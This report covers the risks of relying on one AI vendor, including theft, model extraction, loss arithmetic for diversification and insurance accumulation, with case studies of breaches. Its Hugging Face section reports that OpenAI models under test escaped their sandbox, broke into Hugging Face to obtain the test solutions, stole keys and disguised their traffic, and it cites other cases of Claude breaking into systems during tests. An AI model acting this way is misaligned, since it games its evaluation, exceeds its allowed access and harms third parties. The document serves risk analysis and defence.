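# Dependence on a single AI vendor: how it worsens theft and copying, and how organisations can protect and diversify their models

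## What organisations hand to an AI vendor

An AI vendor is an outside company that supplies an AI model or runs one for others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Their customers are organisations that build their own work or products on those models. Very few customers could make such a model themselves. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) observes that training one from scratch takes so much computing that only a small number of specialised firms do it.

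Those firms train base models, which are general systems that can draft, summarise, classify and answer questions in many fields. A base model is stored as a very large file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Vendors of the leading models keep the file to themselves and sell the use of the model, so customers send their work to the vendor's computers and get answers back. Customers send a good deal of their own property along with that work, and some of it stays with the vendor.

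### One request, there and back

A hypothetical insurer, for example, sells home and motor policies and receives about a thousand claims on a working day. It has built a claims-handling assistant that drafts a decision and a letter for each claim, and a human claims handler approves or changes the draft. One vendor supplies every model the assistant uses.

Suppose a policyholder reports a burst pipe under the kitchen sink. A program on the insurer's servers assembles a bundle of text: the claim, the standing instructions to the model (how to treat water damage, when to suspect fraud, what tone a letter should have), and a list of tools the model may request, such as a policy lookup. The program attaches an access key, a long secret string that identifies the insurer as the paying customer, and sends everything to the vendor over an encrypted connection.

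The vendor's servers decrypt the bundle, check the key, begin metering usage and usually run a filter for misuse. Before the model runs, a search step adds relevant passages from reference documents that the insurer uploaded earlier. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, changes the text that goes into the model but not the model's weights. Many current models produce hidden reasoning before answering, and the vendor withholds this reasoning or returns it in encrypted form.

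The model's first answer is a short piece of structured text requesting the policyholder's record, because the model cannot open the insurer's database. The insurer's software decides whether to allow the lookup, carries it out, and sends the result back along with the earlier text, since the model keeps nothing between calls. The second answer contains the draft letter.

When an insurer uses a vendor's model to process a claim, the vendor's machines handle the claim, the policyholder's name and record, and the insurer's rules for spotting fraud. Encryption protects this data from eavesdroppers in transit, but in an ordinary service the model works on readable text, so the vendor's systems hold the data in readable form. Copies may stay in the vendor's logs for as long as the contract and settings allow.

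Organisations often buy an AI vendor's services through a cloud company. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came through its cloud partners. These customers may have their keys, bills and logs with the cloud company, and have to ask both firms where their data is stored.

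### Who holds what

The simplest arrangement is to use the vendor's model as it is. The customer shapes the results only through the text it sends.

With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples of its past work and the vendor trains the base model further on them. The vendor usually stores the fine-tuned model as an adapter, a small add-on file. In the common low-rank method, the adapter holds a compressed correction to the base weights. For example, a block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers. The correction is the product of two thin blocks, and if each measures 4,096 by 16, the adapter stores 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The adapter works only with the base model it came from, because a correction to one set of weights is meaningless when applied to another.

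In the remaining arrangement, the customer runs its own model, normally an open-weight one, whose developer has published the weights. The customer then holds everything and has to guard and maintain it.

| Asset | Vendor's model as it is | Fine-tuned model hosted by the vendor | Customer's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Vendor | Vendor | Customer holds a copy |
| Fine-tuned model or adapter | None | Vendor; the customer can usually run it but not download it | Customer |
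| Instructions to the model | Customer, with a copy in every request | Same | Customer |
| Reference documents | Customer; the vendor receives passages, or whole files if the customer uploads them | Same, plus the training examples | Customer |
| Logs | Both | Both | Customer |
| Access keys | Customer holds them; the vendor can cancel them | Same | Customer issues its own |
| Test sets | Customer; the questions pass through the vendor at each test | Same | Customer |
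| Tool software | Usually the customer; some vendors offer ready-made connectors and hold the passwords for them | Same | Customer |

The table describes the usual case, but contracts vary. "Customer's own model" assumes that the model runs on the customer's own machines. If the machines are rented, a cloud company is also involved.

Insurers use all of these. *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), by the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers in 25 countries were already using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 38% of respondents add their own documents by retrieval, 21% fine-tune, and 27% do neither. The summary does not separate fine-tuned models that a vendor hosts from those that insurers run themselves. It does report that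 insurers tend to buy ready-made products for general office work and build in-house applications on third-party or open-source models for processes where they hope to gain a competitive advantage.

The invented insurer belongs in that last group, and it chose hosted fine-tuning. It gave the vendor 40,000 past claims with the handlers' decisions, and the vendor trained an adapter on them. The insurer still has the claims data but has no copy of the adapter. It also stores copies of its policy wordings, repair price lists and fraud manual with the vendor, and keeps the originals itself. The vendor keeps request logs for 30 days, while the insurer keeps its own for as long as it keeps the claim file. Every part of the assistant uses the same access key, which is convenient but risky.

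The insurer keeps two assets mostly to itself. One is a test set of 800 past claims with outcomes that senior handlers have agreed on. When the insurer tests a new model version, it sends the vendor the claims without the agreed outcomes. The other is the tool software, which looks up policies, books surveyors and proposes payments of up to €2,000. It runs on the insurer's servers, so the database passwords stay there.

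### Theft, extraction and distillation

Theft here means taking files, data or access keys without permission. Digital theft is nearly always copying, so the original stays in place and the owner may not notice.

Model extraction copies a model's behaviour without breaking into any file store. Someone sends the model many queries, collects the answers, and trains another model on them until it behaves much like the original. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and vendors routinely use it to make small, cheap models from their own large ones. It becomes illicit when the owner's terms forbid it or when someone gained access by deception. Extraction can also involve theft, for instance if the copier sends the queries with a stolen key.

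The type of loss matters more to the customer than the name of the crime. A customer can lose secrecy, correct behaviour or access while keeping the other two. Suppose a thief copies the invented insurer's fraud manual from the vendor's file store. The assistant still works as well as before, but fraudsters can now learn which claims attract attention. Suppose instead that an intruder replaces the adapter with a doctored one. No secret has leaked, but the assistant now recommends paying claims that it should refuse. Finally, suppose the vendor suspends the account while it investigates an incident. The files are safe and the model works correctly, but a thousand claims a day have to wait for people to deal with them.

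Confidential information can also leak without anyone stealing it. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who opened a new account on a chat application and found four conversations already there, apparently other people's.

Stealing a vendor's base weights does not by itself expose customers' files. The vendor finished training the model before the customer sent its first request, and running a model does not change its weights. A thief who stole the base weights from the invented insurer's vendor would have a valuable general model, but not the fraud manual, the claims or the policyholders' names.

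However, if the vendor used customers' data to train a later base model, that model's weights could contain traces of it, since language models sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on. The adapter is more sensitive than the base weights because the vendor trained it on 40,000 real claims. An intruder who got far enough into the vendor's network to copy the weights may also have reached the logs and file stores. Taking data from those would be a separate theft, so a customer has to ask about it separately.

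### How few vendors there are

Market figures differ because they measure different things. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked financial firms whose models they used, and of the 342 that answered, 76% named OpenAI, 57% Google and 35% Anthropic. Firms could name more than one vendor, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. Among traditional institutions, as opposed to young financial technology companies, the figures were 64%, 47% and 24%. The centre warns that the market has changed since the survey.

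The official British figures are older. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three companies made up 44% of the model providers that firms reported and 73% of the cloud providers. The 44% probably understates concentration in language models, because the survey covered every kind of AI and foundation models (another name for base models) were only 17% of the uses. The next survey was due in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and academics, gives a much higher figure, with three providers behind more than 80% of deployments. The report takes that figure from another source, so it is better treated as a rough sign of scale than as a measurement.

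Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, can see which vendors its American clients pay. In August 2026, 43.8% of them paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Those shares were up from 34.4% and 32.3% in April, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Some of the rise may come from a change of method between the two dates, which Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced. Either way, the order of the leading vendors can change within a year while the same few companies stay at the top.

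*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found that 70% of accounts on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models, use at least two providers. This probably overstates how many customers spread their work across vendors, because OpenRouter attracts people who want several. It also carries only about 2% of the world's AI traffic, and its users are disproportionately developers. *State of AI* (2026) reports that open models sometimes carried over 30% of OpenRouter's traffic, but more than half of their use was roleplay and storytelling. Ramp puts open-source use at no more than 3.6% of businesses, which is a better guide for an insurer than OpenRouter's figure.

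A company with two vendors can still depend on just one of them for a particular task. If the invented insurer's office staff used a second vendor's chatbot for their emails, a survey would count the insurer as a customer of two vendors, but its claims assistant would still stop working if the vendor behind it stopped service. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) repeats a survey finding that only 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a vendor they already had. It concludes that companies add vendors more often than they replace them.

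Two groups of researchers have tried to map these dependencies. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 model developers and searched Google for news of their partnerships, deals and investments, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then extracted the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that hardly appear. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in every detail, could not check four, and found one with the wrong status. Some of the dependencies are indirect. In one entry, for example, ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud.

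To measure concentration they took each company's share of the recorded relationships, squared it, and added up the squares. This is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

One divided by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would have the same index. The network of model relationships has 1,204 companies and an index of 0.036, which is equivalent to about 28 equal-sized companies. The top tenth of companies hold 84.6% of the relationships. The network for chips and computing is more concentrated, with 740 companies and an index equivalent to about 18 equal-sized ones.

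These numbers count documented relationships, so a press release about a pilot project can weigh as much as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. But the search started from 36 named companies and was bound to find them at the centre, which biases the results in the other direction. The study is strong evidence of which companies are connected, but weaker evidence of how much of the market any of them controls.

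Ma and colleagues studied open models, which the market figures mostly exclude. They identified 2,975 models used by 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A program then traced these models' ancestors and descendants, using the notes on each model's page that name the model it was fine-tuned from. This produced a set of 109,211 models, of which 98,436, or 90.1%, trace back to 161 root models. One chain of fine-tuning was 40 steps long.

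The notes come from whoever uploaded the model and may be missing or wrong. The study also counts uploads, not use, so an abandoned experiment counts as much as a model in daily service. Even so, the models in the family tree descend from very few roots. If the invented insurer moved its assistant to one of these models, it would hold its own copy of the weights, which no vendor could suspend. It would still depend on how well someone else had trained the root model.

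## Why the same theft costs more when everything sits with one vendor

A customer with a single vendor can lose secrecy, correct behaviour and access in one event. Suppose the invented insurer's secrets (its past claims, its adapter and its fraud manual) are worth €6 million to it, and each day without the claims assistant costs €100,000. If an intruder copies everything and the vendor suspends the service for 18 days while it investigates, the insurer loses €6 million from the theft and €1.8 million from the suspension. If it had kept half its secrets and half its work with another vendor, the same intrusion would have exposed €3 million of secrets and interrupted half the work.

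That comparison makes the second vendor look too good, because it ignores that a second vendor also gives thieves a second place to break into. A small loss model can weigh the two effects against each other. Its numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of any real vendor's security. The loss model has no separate term for correct behaviour. A doctored adapter causes wrong payments until someone notices, and the insurer then loses access to it because it has to be switched off.

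### Copying secrets and dividing them

Let p be the chance that thieves breach a given vendor in a given year, and assume that p = 4%, or once in 25 years on average. Suppose the insurer gives the same secrets to n vendors whose breaches are independent. The chance that all of them get through the year safely is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With three vendors, the chance that at least one leaks in a year is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%. One leak is enough to expose a secret, so the insurer's expected yearly loss rises from €240,000 with one vendor (4% of €6 million) to about €690,000 with three.

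The insurer could instead divide the secrets into three equal parts, perhaps by region, and give one to each vendor. Each part is worth €2 million and has a 4% chance of leaking, so the expected loss is 3 × 4% × €2 million = €240,000, the same as with one vendor. The chance of losing at least one part is still 11.5%, but the chance of losing all three in the same year is only 0.04³, or 0.0064%, which is about once in 15,600 years.

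Some secrets are useful to a thief even in part. A thief with a third of the fraud manual can already exploit the rules in it. Each breach also brings costs, such as lawyers and investigators, that hardly depend on its size. At an assumed €500,000 per breach, these add €20,000 a year to the expected loss with one vendor and €60,000 with three.

The 0.0064% figure also depends heavily on the breaches being independent. If a fifth of each vendor's breach risk comes from causes that hit all three together, such as a flaw in software they all run, the chance of losing everything is about 0.2 × 4% + (0.8 × 4%)³ = 0.80%. This is 125 times the independent figure, though still a fifth of the 4% risk with one vendor. The expected loss of the divided secrets stays at €240,000, because expected losses add up the same way whether or not the breaches coincide.

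### How long the work stops

When a vendor cuts off service, the insurer loses money until the service returns or a replacement takes over, whichever comes first:

access loss = daily cost × the shorter of outage length and switching time

The assumed cost of €100,000 a day is €100 for each of the thousand daily claims, and covers overtime, temporary staff and compensation for late payments. An 18-day cut-off costs €1.8 million if the insurer has no alternative, but €0.2 million if it can switch to another vendor in two days. A two-day switch saves nothing in a one-day outage, so the second vendor's value depends on how well the insurer has prepared, for instance by testing a fallback model.

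Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, use a fuller formula for cloud outages. In their model a backup plan restores only part of the lost activity, and customers need time to recover after the service returns, during which the loss falls in a straight line to zero. Assume that the invented insurer still loses 30% of the daily cost after switching, because the fallback has no adapter and handlers must correct more drafts. Assume also that recovery takes four days. The loss is then:

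€100,000 × (2 + 0.3 × 16) + €100,000 × 0.3 × 4 ÷ 2 = €740,000

Without a fallback, the same formula gives €2 million. An imperfect fallback therefore still avoids well over half of the loss.

The daily cost is the hardest of these inputs to estimate. Lopez and Nkameni start from a rule in a Lloyd's report, which puts the cost of a day's interruption at 1/365 of annual turnover. By that rule, a company with a turnover of €36.5 million would lose €100,000 a day if it stopped work completely. An insurer with roughly 250,000 claims a year would normally be much larger, so assuming a loss of €100,000 a day implies that only a small part of its business stops.

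### When both vendors fail

Assume that each vendor has a yearly chance q = 2% of an 18-day cut-off. If the two vendors' cut-offs were independent, both would happen in the same year with probability q², or 0.04%. But different vendors' systems can share weaknesses, as researchers at Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn according to Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*. Let b be the fraction of each vendor's outage risk that comes from shared causes, and assume it is 20%. Then:

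chance that both fail ≈ bq + ((1 − b)q)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, 0.40%. The second is the chance that both vendors fail from separate causes, 0.03%. The total is 0.43%, more than ten times the figure if all failures were independent. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model.

A third vendor hardly helps, because the shared term makes up 94% of the total. If the shared cause takes down all three vendors, adding the third lowers the chance of total failure only from 0.43% to 0.40%. The second term is a little too high, because two separate 18-day cut-offs in the same year would overlap only about one time in ten. The result depends mostly on b, and 20% is a guess. The chance of a joint failure is 0.14% if b is 5% and 1.01% if b is 50%.

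A backup can fail from the same cause as the original. Lopez and Nkameni note that when a fire destroyed an OVHcloud data centre in 2021, some customers also lost their backups because they were stored in the same building.

### What a second vendor changes

Adding a vendor makes a leak more likely, because a secret leaks if any vendor holding it is breached. It also makes a long stoppage less likely, because work stops for long only if every vendor that could do it is down. The table combines the assumptions above for the invented insurer, but leaves out the fixed costs of a breach, the recovery days and the price of maintaining a second vendor.

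| Arrangement | Expected yearly loss of secrecy | Expected yearly loss of access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor | €240,000 | €36,000 | €276,000 |
| Two vendors, with everything copied to both | €470,000 | €11,000 | €481,000 |
| Two vendors, with secrets withheld from the second | €240,000 | €18,000 | €258,000 |
| Two vendors, with secrets and work divided equally | €240,000 | €18,000 | €258,000 |

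The last two rows assume that the fallback works less well without the missing documents, so 30% of the daily cost remains. In the second row, the fallback has everything it needs, so none of the daily cost remains.

On these assumptions, a second vendor reduces the insurer's losses from lost access but increases its losses from leaks, unless the insurer divides its data between the vendors or withholds some of it. Giving the second vendor a copy of everything would save money only if the secrets were worth less than about €660,000. Above that value, the extra risk of a leak costs more than the €25,000 a year that better access saves. Any vendor that processes a claim has to see it, so withholding data protects the fraud manual and the 40,000 training examples better than the names of current policyholders.

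A fallback without the secrets saves only about €18,000 a year on average, and few companies could maintain and test one for so little. The saving is small because the assumed cut-off is rare. If q were 10%, it would be about €82,000. An insurer might still pay more than the average saving to avoid a single loss of €1.8 million, just as its policyholders pay more in premiums than they expect to claim.

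### When one strong vendor is safer

The comparison so far assumes that every vendor is equally likely to be breached, but a large vendor may protect data much better than several small ones. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, observes in *Third-party dependencies in cloud services* (2019) that cloud companies invest heavily in security and spread their infrastructure across regions, which may make individual institutions considerably more resilient. In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) simulated networks running a mixture of software and found that diversity does not necessarily improve security. The outcome depended on how vulnerable the added software was.

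How much more secure the large vendor must be depends on what the customer wants to avoid. In this comparison, the large vendor's yearly breach chance stays at the assumed 4%, and the three smaller vendors all have the same chance as each other.

| What the customer wants to minimise | The large vendor is safer if each small vendor's yearly breach chance is above |
|---|---|
| The chance of any leak, with the same secrets copied to all three | 1.35% |
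| The expected loss, with the secrets divided in three | 4% |
| The chance of losing everything, with the secrets divided and breaches independent | 34% |
| The same, with a fifth of the breach risk shared | 18% |

The argument for one strong vendor is therefore very good when the alternative is to give several vendors a full copy, because three small vendors would each have to be about three times as secure as the large one just to match it. When the alternative is to divide the material among vendors, the large vendor still gives the lower average loss if it is more secure. The argument is weakest for a customer that mainly fears losing everything at once, because dividing the material among the small vendors could be the better choice even if each were four times as easy to breach.

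A vendor's chance of being breached also depends on how often people attack it. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, accept that size can improve security, for example because an antivirus company with more users sees new malicious software sooner. But large targets also attract more attacks. They imagine a large organisation that repels 99.9% of attacks and a small one that repels 75%. If the small organisation would face one attack a year on its own, it is safer handing its security to the large one only if the large one faces at most 287 attacks a year, because the chance of repelling all 287 is 0.999²⁸⁷, or about 75%. If the small organisation would face two attacks, the limit rises to 575. By the same calculation, a vendor that repels 99.9% of attacks would have the assumed 4% breach chance if it faced about 41 attacks a year.

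These numbers are hypothetical, and the calculation treats each attack as an independent attempt that exposes every customer if it succeeds. Geer and colleagues point out that large organisations can put several barriers in an attacker's way, and the multiplication then favours the defender. But they also cite data on 300 companies in which large companies took a median of 47 days longer than small ones to fix half of the known flaws that nobody was yet exploiting. Those data describe companies in general, so they are weak evidence about specialist AI vendors.

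The argument gives the invented insurer a good reason not to send the fraud manual to a small, little-known vendor just to have a second one. It is a weaker reason to go without a fallback, because a fallback needs none of the stored secrets and is useful even if it is somewhat less reliable than the main vendor. It also helps little in choosing between the leading vendors, since all of them are large.

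Relying on a shared provider can make each customer safer but the whole market more fragile. *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (Asensio, Bouveret and Harris, 2021) modelled 20 financial firms that either ran a critical service themselves or bought it from a few cloud providers. It estimated the cloud outage rate from Google Cloud's published record. There was no data on the firms' own outages, so it used the records of clearing houses, which settle trades between financial firms. The chance of a new outage in any hour was 0.056% in the cloud, about a third of the 0.18% for firms running the service themselves, but cloud outages lasted longer. A cloud outage also stopped all of a provider's customers at once. The chance that at least three firms would be down for the same two hours was around a thousand times higher with cloud providers than without.

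When every firm had a backup with another cloud provider, the risk fell to roughly its original level. This assumes that firms can switch instantly and that the providers are independent, and Asensio and colleagues acknowledge that shared weaknesses would make the backup less effective. They also found that when only outages of eight hours or more did wider damage, doubling the speed of repair reduced the risk more than halving the number of outages. Individual firms may still choose not to pay for a backup, because much of the benefit goes to others.

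### Losses that strike many customers together

Insurance companies have studied this problem for longer than AI customers have, because it threatens their business. Suppose a hypothetical cyber insurer covers 1,000 companies against a long cut-off by their AI vendor, and each company has a 2% chance of a claim each year. The insurer expects 20 claims a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never see more than 40, and it can set its premiums accordingly. If all 1,000 companies use the same vendor and every cut-off affects all of them, the average is still 20, but each year the insurer has a 98% chance of no claims and a 2% chance of 1,000.

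Insurers call this build-up of linked losses accumulation, and they have traditionally refused to cover it. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006) describes policies that excluded failures of electricity and telecommunications networks for this reason. Later researchers tried to include the linked losses in their calculations. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) starts with a standard model of how often claims arrive and how large they are, then adds dependence between the insured companies.

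Lopez and Nkameni separate ordinary years, with isolated claims, from stressed ones, in which a provider's outage hits all its customers. For each cloud provider, they add up how much of the insured companies' turnover depends on it. They then look for the mix of providers that minimises a weighted sum of the variance of losses in ordinary years and the losses from a complete failure of each provider. Considering ordinary profit alone would draw the insurer towards riskier providers, because premiums in their model rise with expected losses. They do not estimate how likely a complete failure is, because so few have happened. The method can therefore show an insurer where it is overexposed, but not what premium would cover the risk.

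*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products, policy add-ons and exclusions. None of the products covered losses that accumulate across many customers when one model vendor fails. The paper argues that no customer would pay a premium large enough to cover the worst case. The comparison used public descriptions, so private contracts may be more generous. Some existing policies might also still pay for one customer's loss.

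The same study considers six ways of handling accumulated losses, from vendors' promises to compensate customers to a government guarantee. It expects customers' own diversification to come early because that needs no new law or market, but treats it as diversification only if the second vendor's capacity is "real rather than nominal". Catastrophe bonds, which pay out when a defined disaster happens, have not appeared for AI because nobody has agreed on what should trigger a payout. The length of a vendor's outage is not a reliable guide to the insured losses it causes.

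Insurers that do sell AI cover exclude large outages at model vendors and cap payouts in the tens of millions of dollars, according to Trout and colleagues. They call these tools blunt but effective, and want insurers to build proper catastrophe models instead. Their lead author works for a company that insures AI systems and would benefit from a larger market. Trout and colleagues also believe that most application developers keep a working backup with another vendor, which would reduce losses, but they give no figures for this.

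Insurers have begun to treat a vendor outage as a realistic event. A report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM includes an outage at a critical AI provider among four loss scenarios, without specifying which type of policy would pay (Hinton, 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*). Insurers also use these vendors, and the broker Aon has warned that failures at major technology providers could expose insurers to systemic losses (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). In the worst case, a cyber insurer could receive a thousand claims on a day when its own claims software is down.

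The invented home and motor insurer would buy such cover. If its cyber policy excludes outages that affect a vendor's customers in general, the company has to bear the €1.8 million itself when the whole service fails. The policy might still pay if the vendor suspended only the company's account.

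## Theft of data, keys and fine-tuned models held by the vendor

Vendors keep customers' material in several places, and an intruder usually reaches only some of them. In the loss model above, by contrast, a single breach exposes everything the vendor holds.

### What a thief could take

An AI vendor's systems form roughly three layers. The inner layer contains the machines that run the models, along with the weights, adapters, uploaded files and request logs. The middle layer contains the account systems, with customers' names, email addresses, bills and access keys. The outer layer is the business software that any company uses for sales, payroll and internal chat, much of which comes from other suppliers.

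Some of the vendor's engineers need access to the central systems to keep the service running. Reviewers may read requests flagged by a misuse filter, and support staff may open a customer's files to solve a problem. If the customer buys through a cloud company, some of that company's staff may have access too. An intruder who steals one of these people's logins can read whatever that person can.

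How much an intruder can read depends on how long the vendor keeps the data. The invented insurer's vendor keeps logs for 30 days, or about 21 working days, so it holds roughly 21,000 claims at any time. An intruder who copies the logs and then watches new requests for a working week gets another 5,000, for a total of 26,000. If the vendor deleted logs at once, the same intruder would get only the 5,000, about four-fifths fewer. Deleting logs would not protect the fraud manual and the adapter, which stay with the vendor until the insurer removes them.

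Vendors have a reason to keep logs, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic now offers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026).

For the invented insurer, some thefts are much easier to put right than others:

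| What the thief takes | What the thief can do with it | What the insurer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | Use the models at the insurer's expense, and perhaps read or delete stored files | Cancel the key, which stops further use |
| Account records | Write convincing fake emails to the insurer's staff | Warn the staff |
| Request logs | Read policyholders' names, addresses and claims | Tell the policyholders; nobody can make the data secret again |
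| Fraud manual | Learn which claims attract attention | Change the rules, which takes months of work |
| Adapter | Run the insurer's fine-tuned model, if the thief also has the base model | Very little |

The condition in the last row protects the insurer only if the vendor keeps the base weights secret. If the base model is open-weight, the stolen adapter works immediately, and the thief can also try to make the model repeat details of the insurance claims it was trained on. Stealing an access key may be easier, because the key lets the thief run the fine-tuned model on the vendor's machines without copying any file.

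### Breaches that began at a supplier

In November 2025 attackers obtained data about OpenAI's customers by breaking into Mixpanel, an analytics company that tracked use of the website where developers and businesses manage their OpenAI accounts. The attackers did not enter OpenAI's own systems. The attack began with a fraudulent text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025).

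The stolen file held names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, and the identification numbers of users and organisations. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the attackers did not get chats, requests to the models, usage data, passwords, access keys or payment details. OpenAI therefore did not advise customers to replace their keys, but it warned them about fake emails. That warning matters because an employee of the invented insurer could easily believe a message that quoted the company's correct identification number and asked for the access key "for verification".

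Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 8 or 9 November (the two accounts differ). It gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI published its notice the next day. For more than two weeks, customers could therefore have received such an email without knowing why they should be suspicious. In December OpenAI corrected the notice to add that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users, whom it had already told. OpenAI also stopped using Mixpanel.

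A supplier was involved again in April 2026, when outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and offered it only to selected companies. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used that person's login and information from a data leak at Mercor, another AI company.

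Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence of any effect on its own core systems, according to The Next Web. The details come from one anonymous person and documents that Bloomberg saw. The group gained free use of the model and seems to have used it for harmless tasks. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it copied the weights or read customers' data. The worry for customers is that one contractor's login helped the group access a model that Anthropic was trying hard to restrict.

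In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems. It had a form of permission, because Anthropic runs a bug bounty, a programme that invites outsiders to look for security flaws under set rules. Cathedral's AI agents found a way in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. They reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models.

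*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 based on the *Washington Post*, gives the fullest account of what this meant for customers. Anthropic said that the systems contained business contacts for some customers and partners, and basic account records. Cathedral did not reach customers' messages to the models, the models' answers, the code of the AI systems or the weights. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which the 12-hour figure does not include.

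The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral, which sells security tools, called its findings a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating, breaking some of the bounty's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Post* and judged the problem significant. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though every company finds this difficult.

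In all three cases the intruders got in through a supplier. No intruder reported reaching the text that customers send to models, and no vendor admitted losing it. This is mildly reassuring about the central systems of the largest vendors, but the sample is small and includes only intrusions that somebody noticed and made public.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face went deeper. Hugging Face stores private models and datasets for its users, so it is a vendor to them in much the same way as OpenAI is to the invented insurer. The intruders were OpenAI models that the company was testing to see how well they could break into computer systems (OpenAI, 2026). Some safeguards were switched off, and the test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test,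 which they guessed might be stored there.

They were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 July until the company cut them off on 13 July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they obtained passwords and keys for those systems, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access keys. The company had found no tampering with public models or datasets, but was still investigating whether the intruder had reached customers' data. On 27 July, users learned that the only customer content the models had opened was five datasets, apparently connected with the test, and that the only customer records they had opened were technical data about search queries. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes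 these findings from the company's timeline.

OpenAI took longer to notice. On the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it to ask whether OpenAI had been affected, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face keys it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that its own models were responsible.

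Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the figure of five datasets counts the customer content that Hugging Face identified and does not measure how far the intrusion reached. Early findings can also be too low. The models had disguised their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators later recovered, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A vendor that reports no evidence of copying in the first week may not yet know how to read its logs.

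When noze reviewed the timeline, it noted that no outsider had confirmed the findings. OpenAI has since published its own reconstruction, and the security company CrowdStrike checked the main points. The two companies' accounts agree on the outline, which makes it more credible than a single victim's report, although CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI.

Organisations may also depend on a vendor's models to investigate an attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the vendors' misuse filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from going to another company. A customer whose only AI vendor has suffered a breach could face the same refusal, and would have even more reason not to send that vendor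 its evidence.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which a model, in these cases Claude, broke into real systems during a test. Anthropic has told the organisations affected.

### Stolen access keys

An access key works for anyone who has it. The vendor's servers check that the key is valid, but usually cannot detect whether the insurer or a thief sent it. People lose keys in ordinary ways, such as leaving them in code they publish or typing them into a fake website. According to OpenAI, its models found 14 Hugging Face users' keys in a single public dataset before they broke into Hugging Face. Those users' carelessness helped the models break into a system that many other customers relied on.

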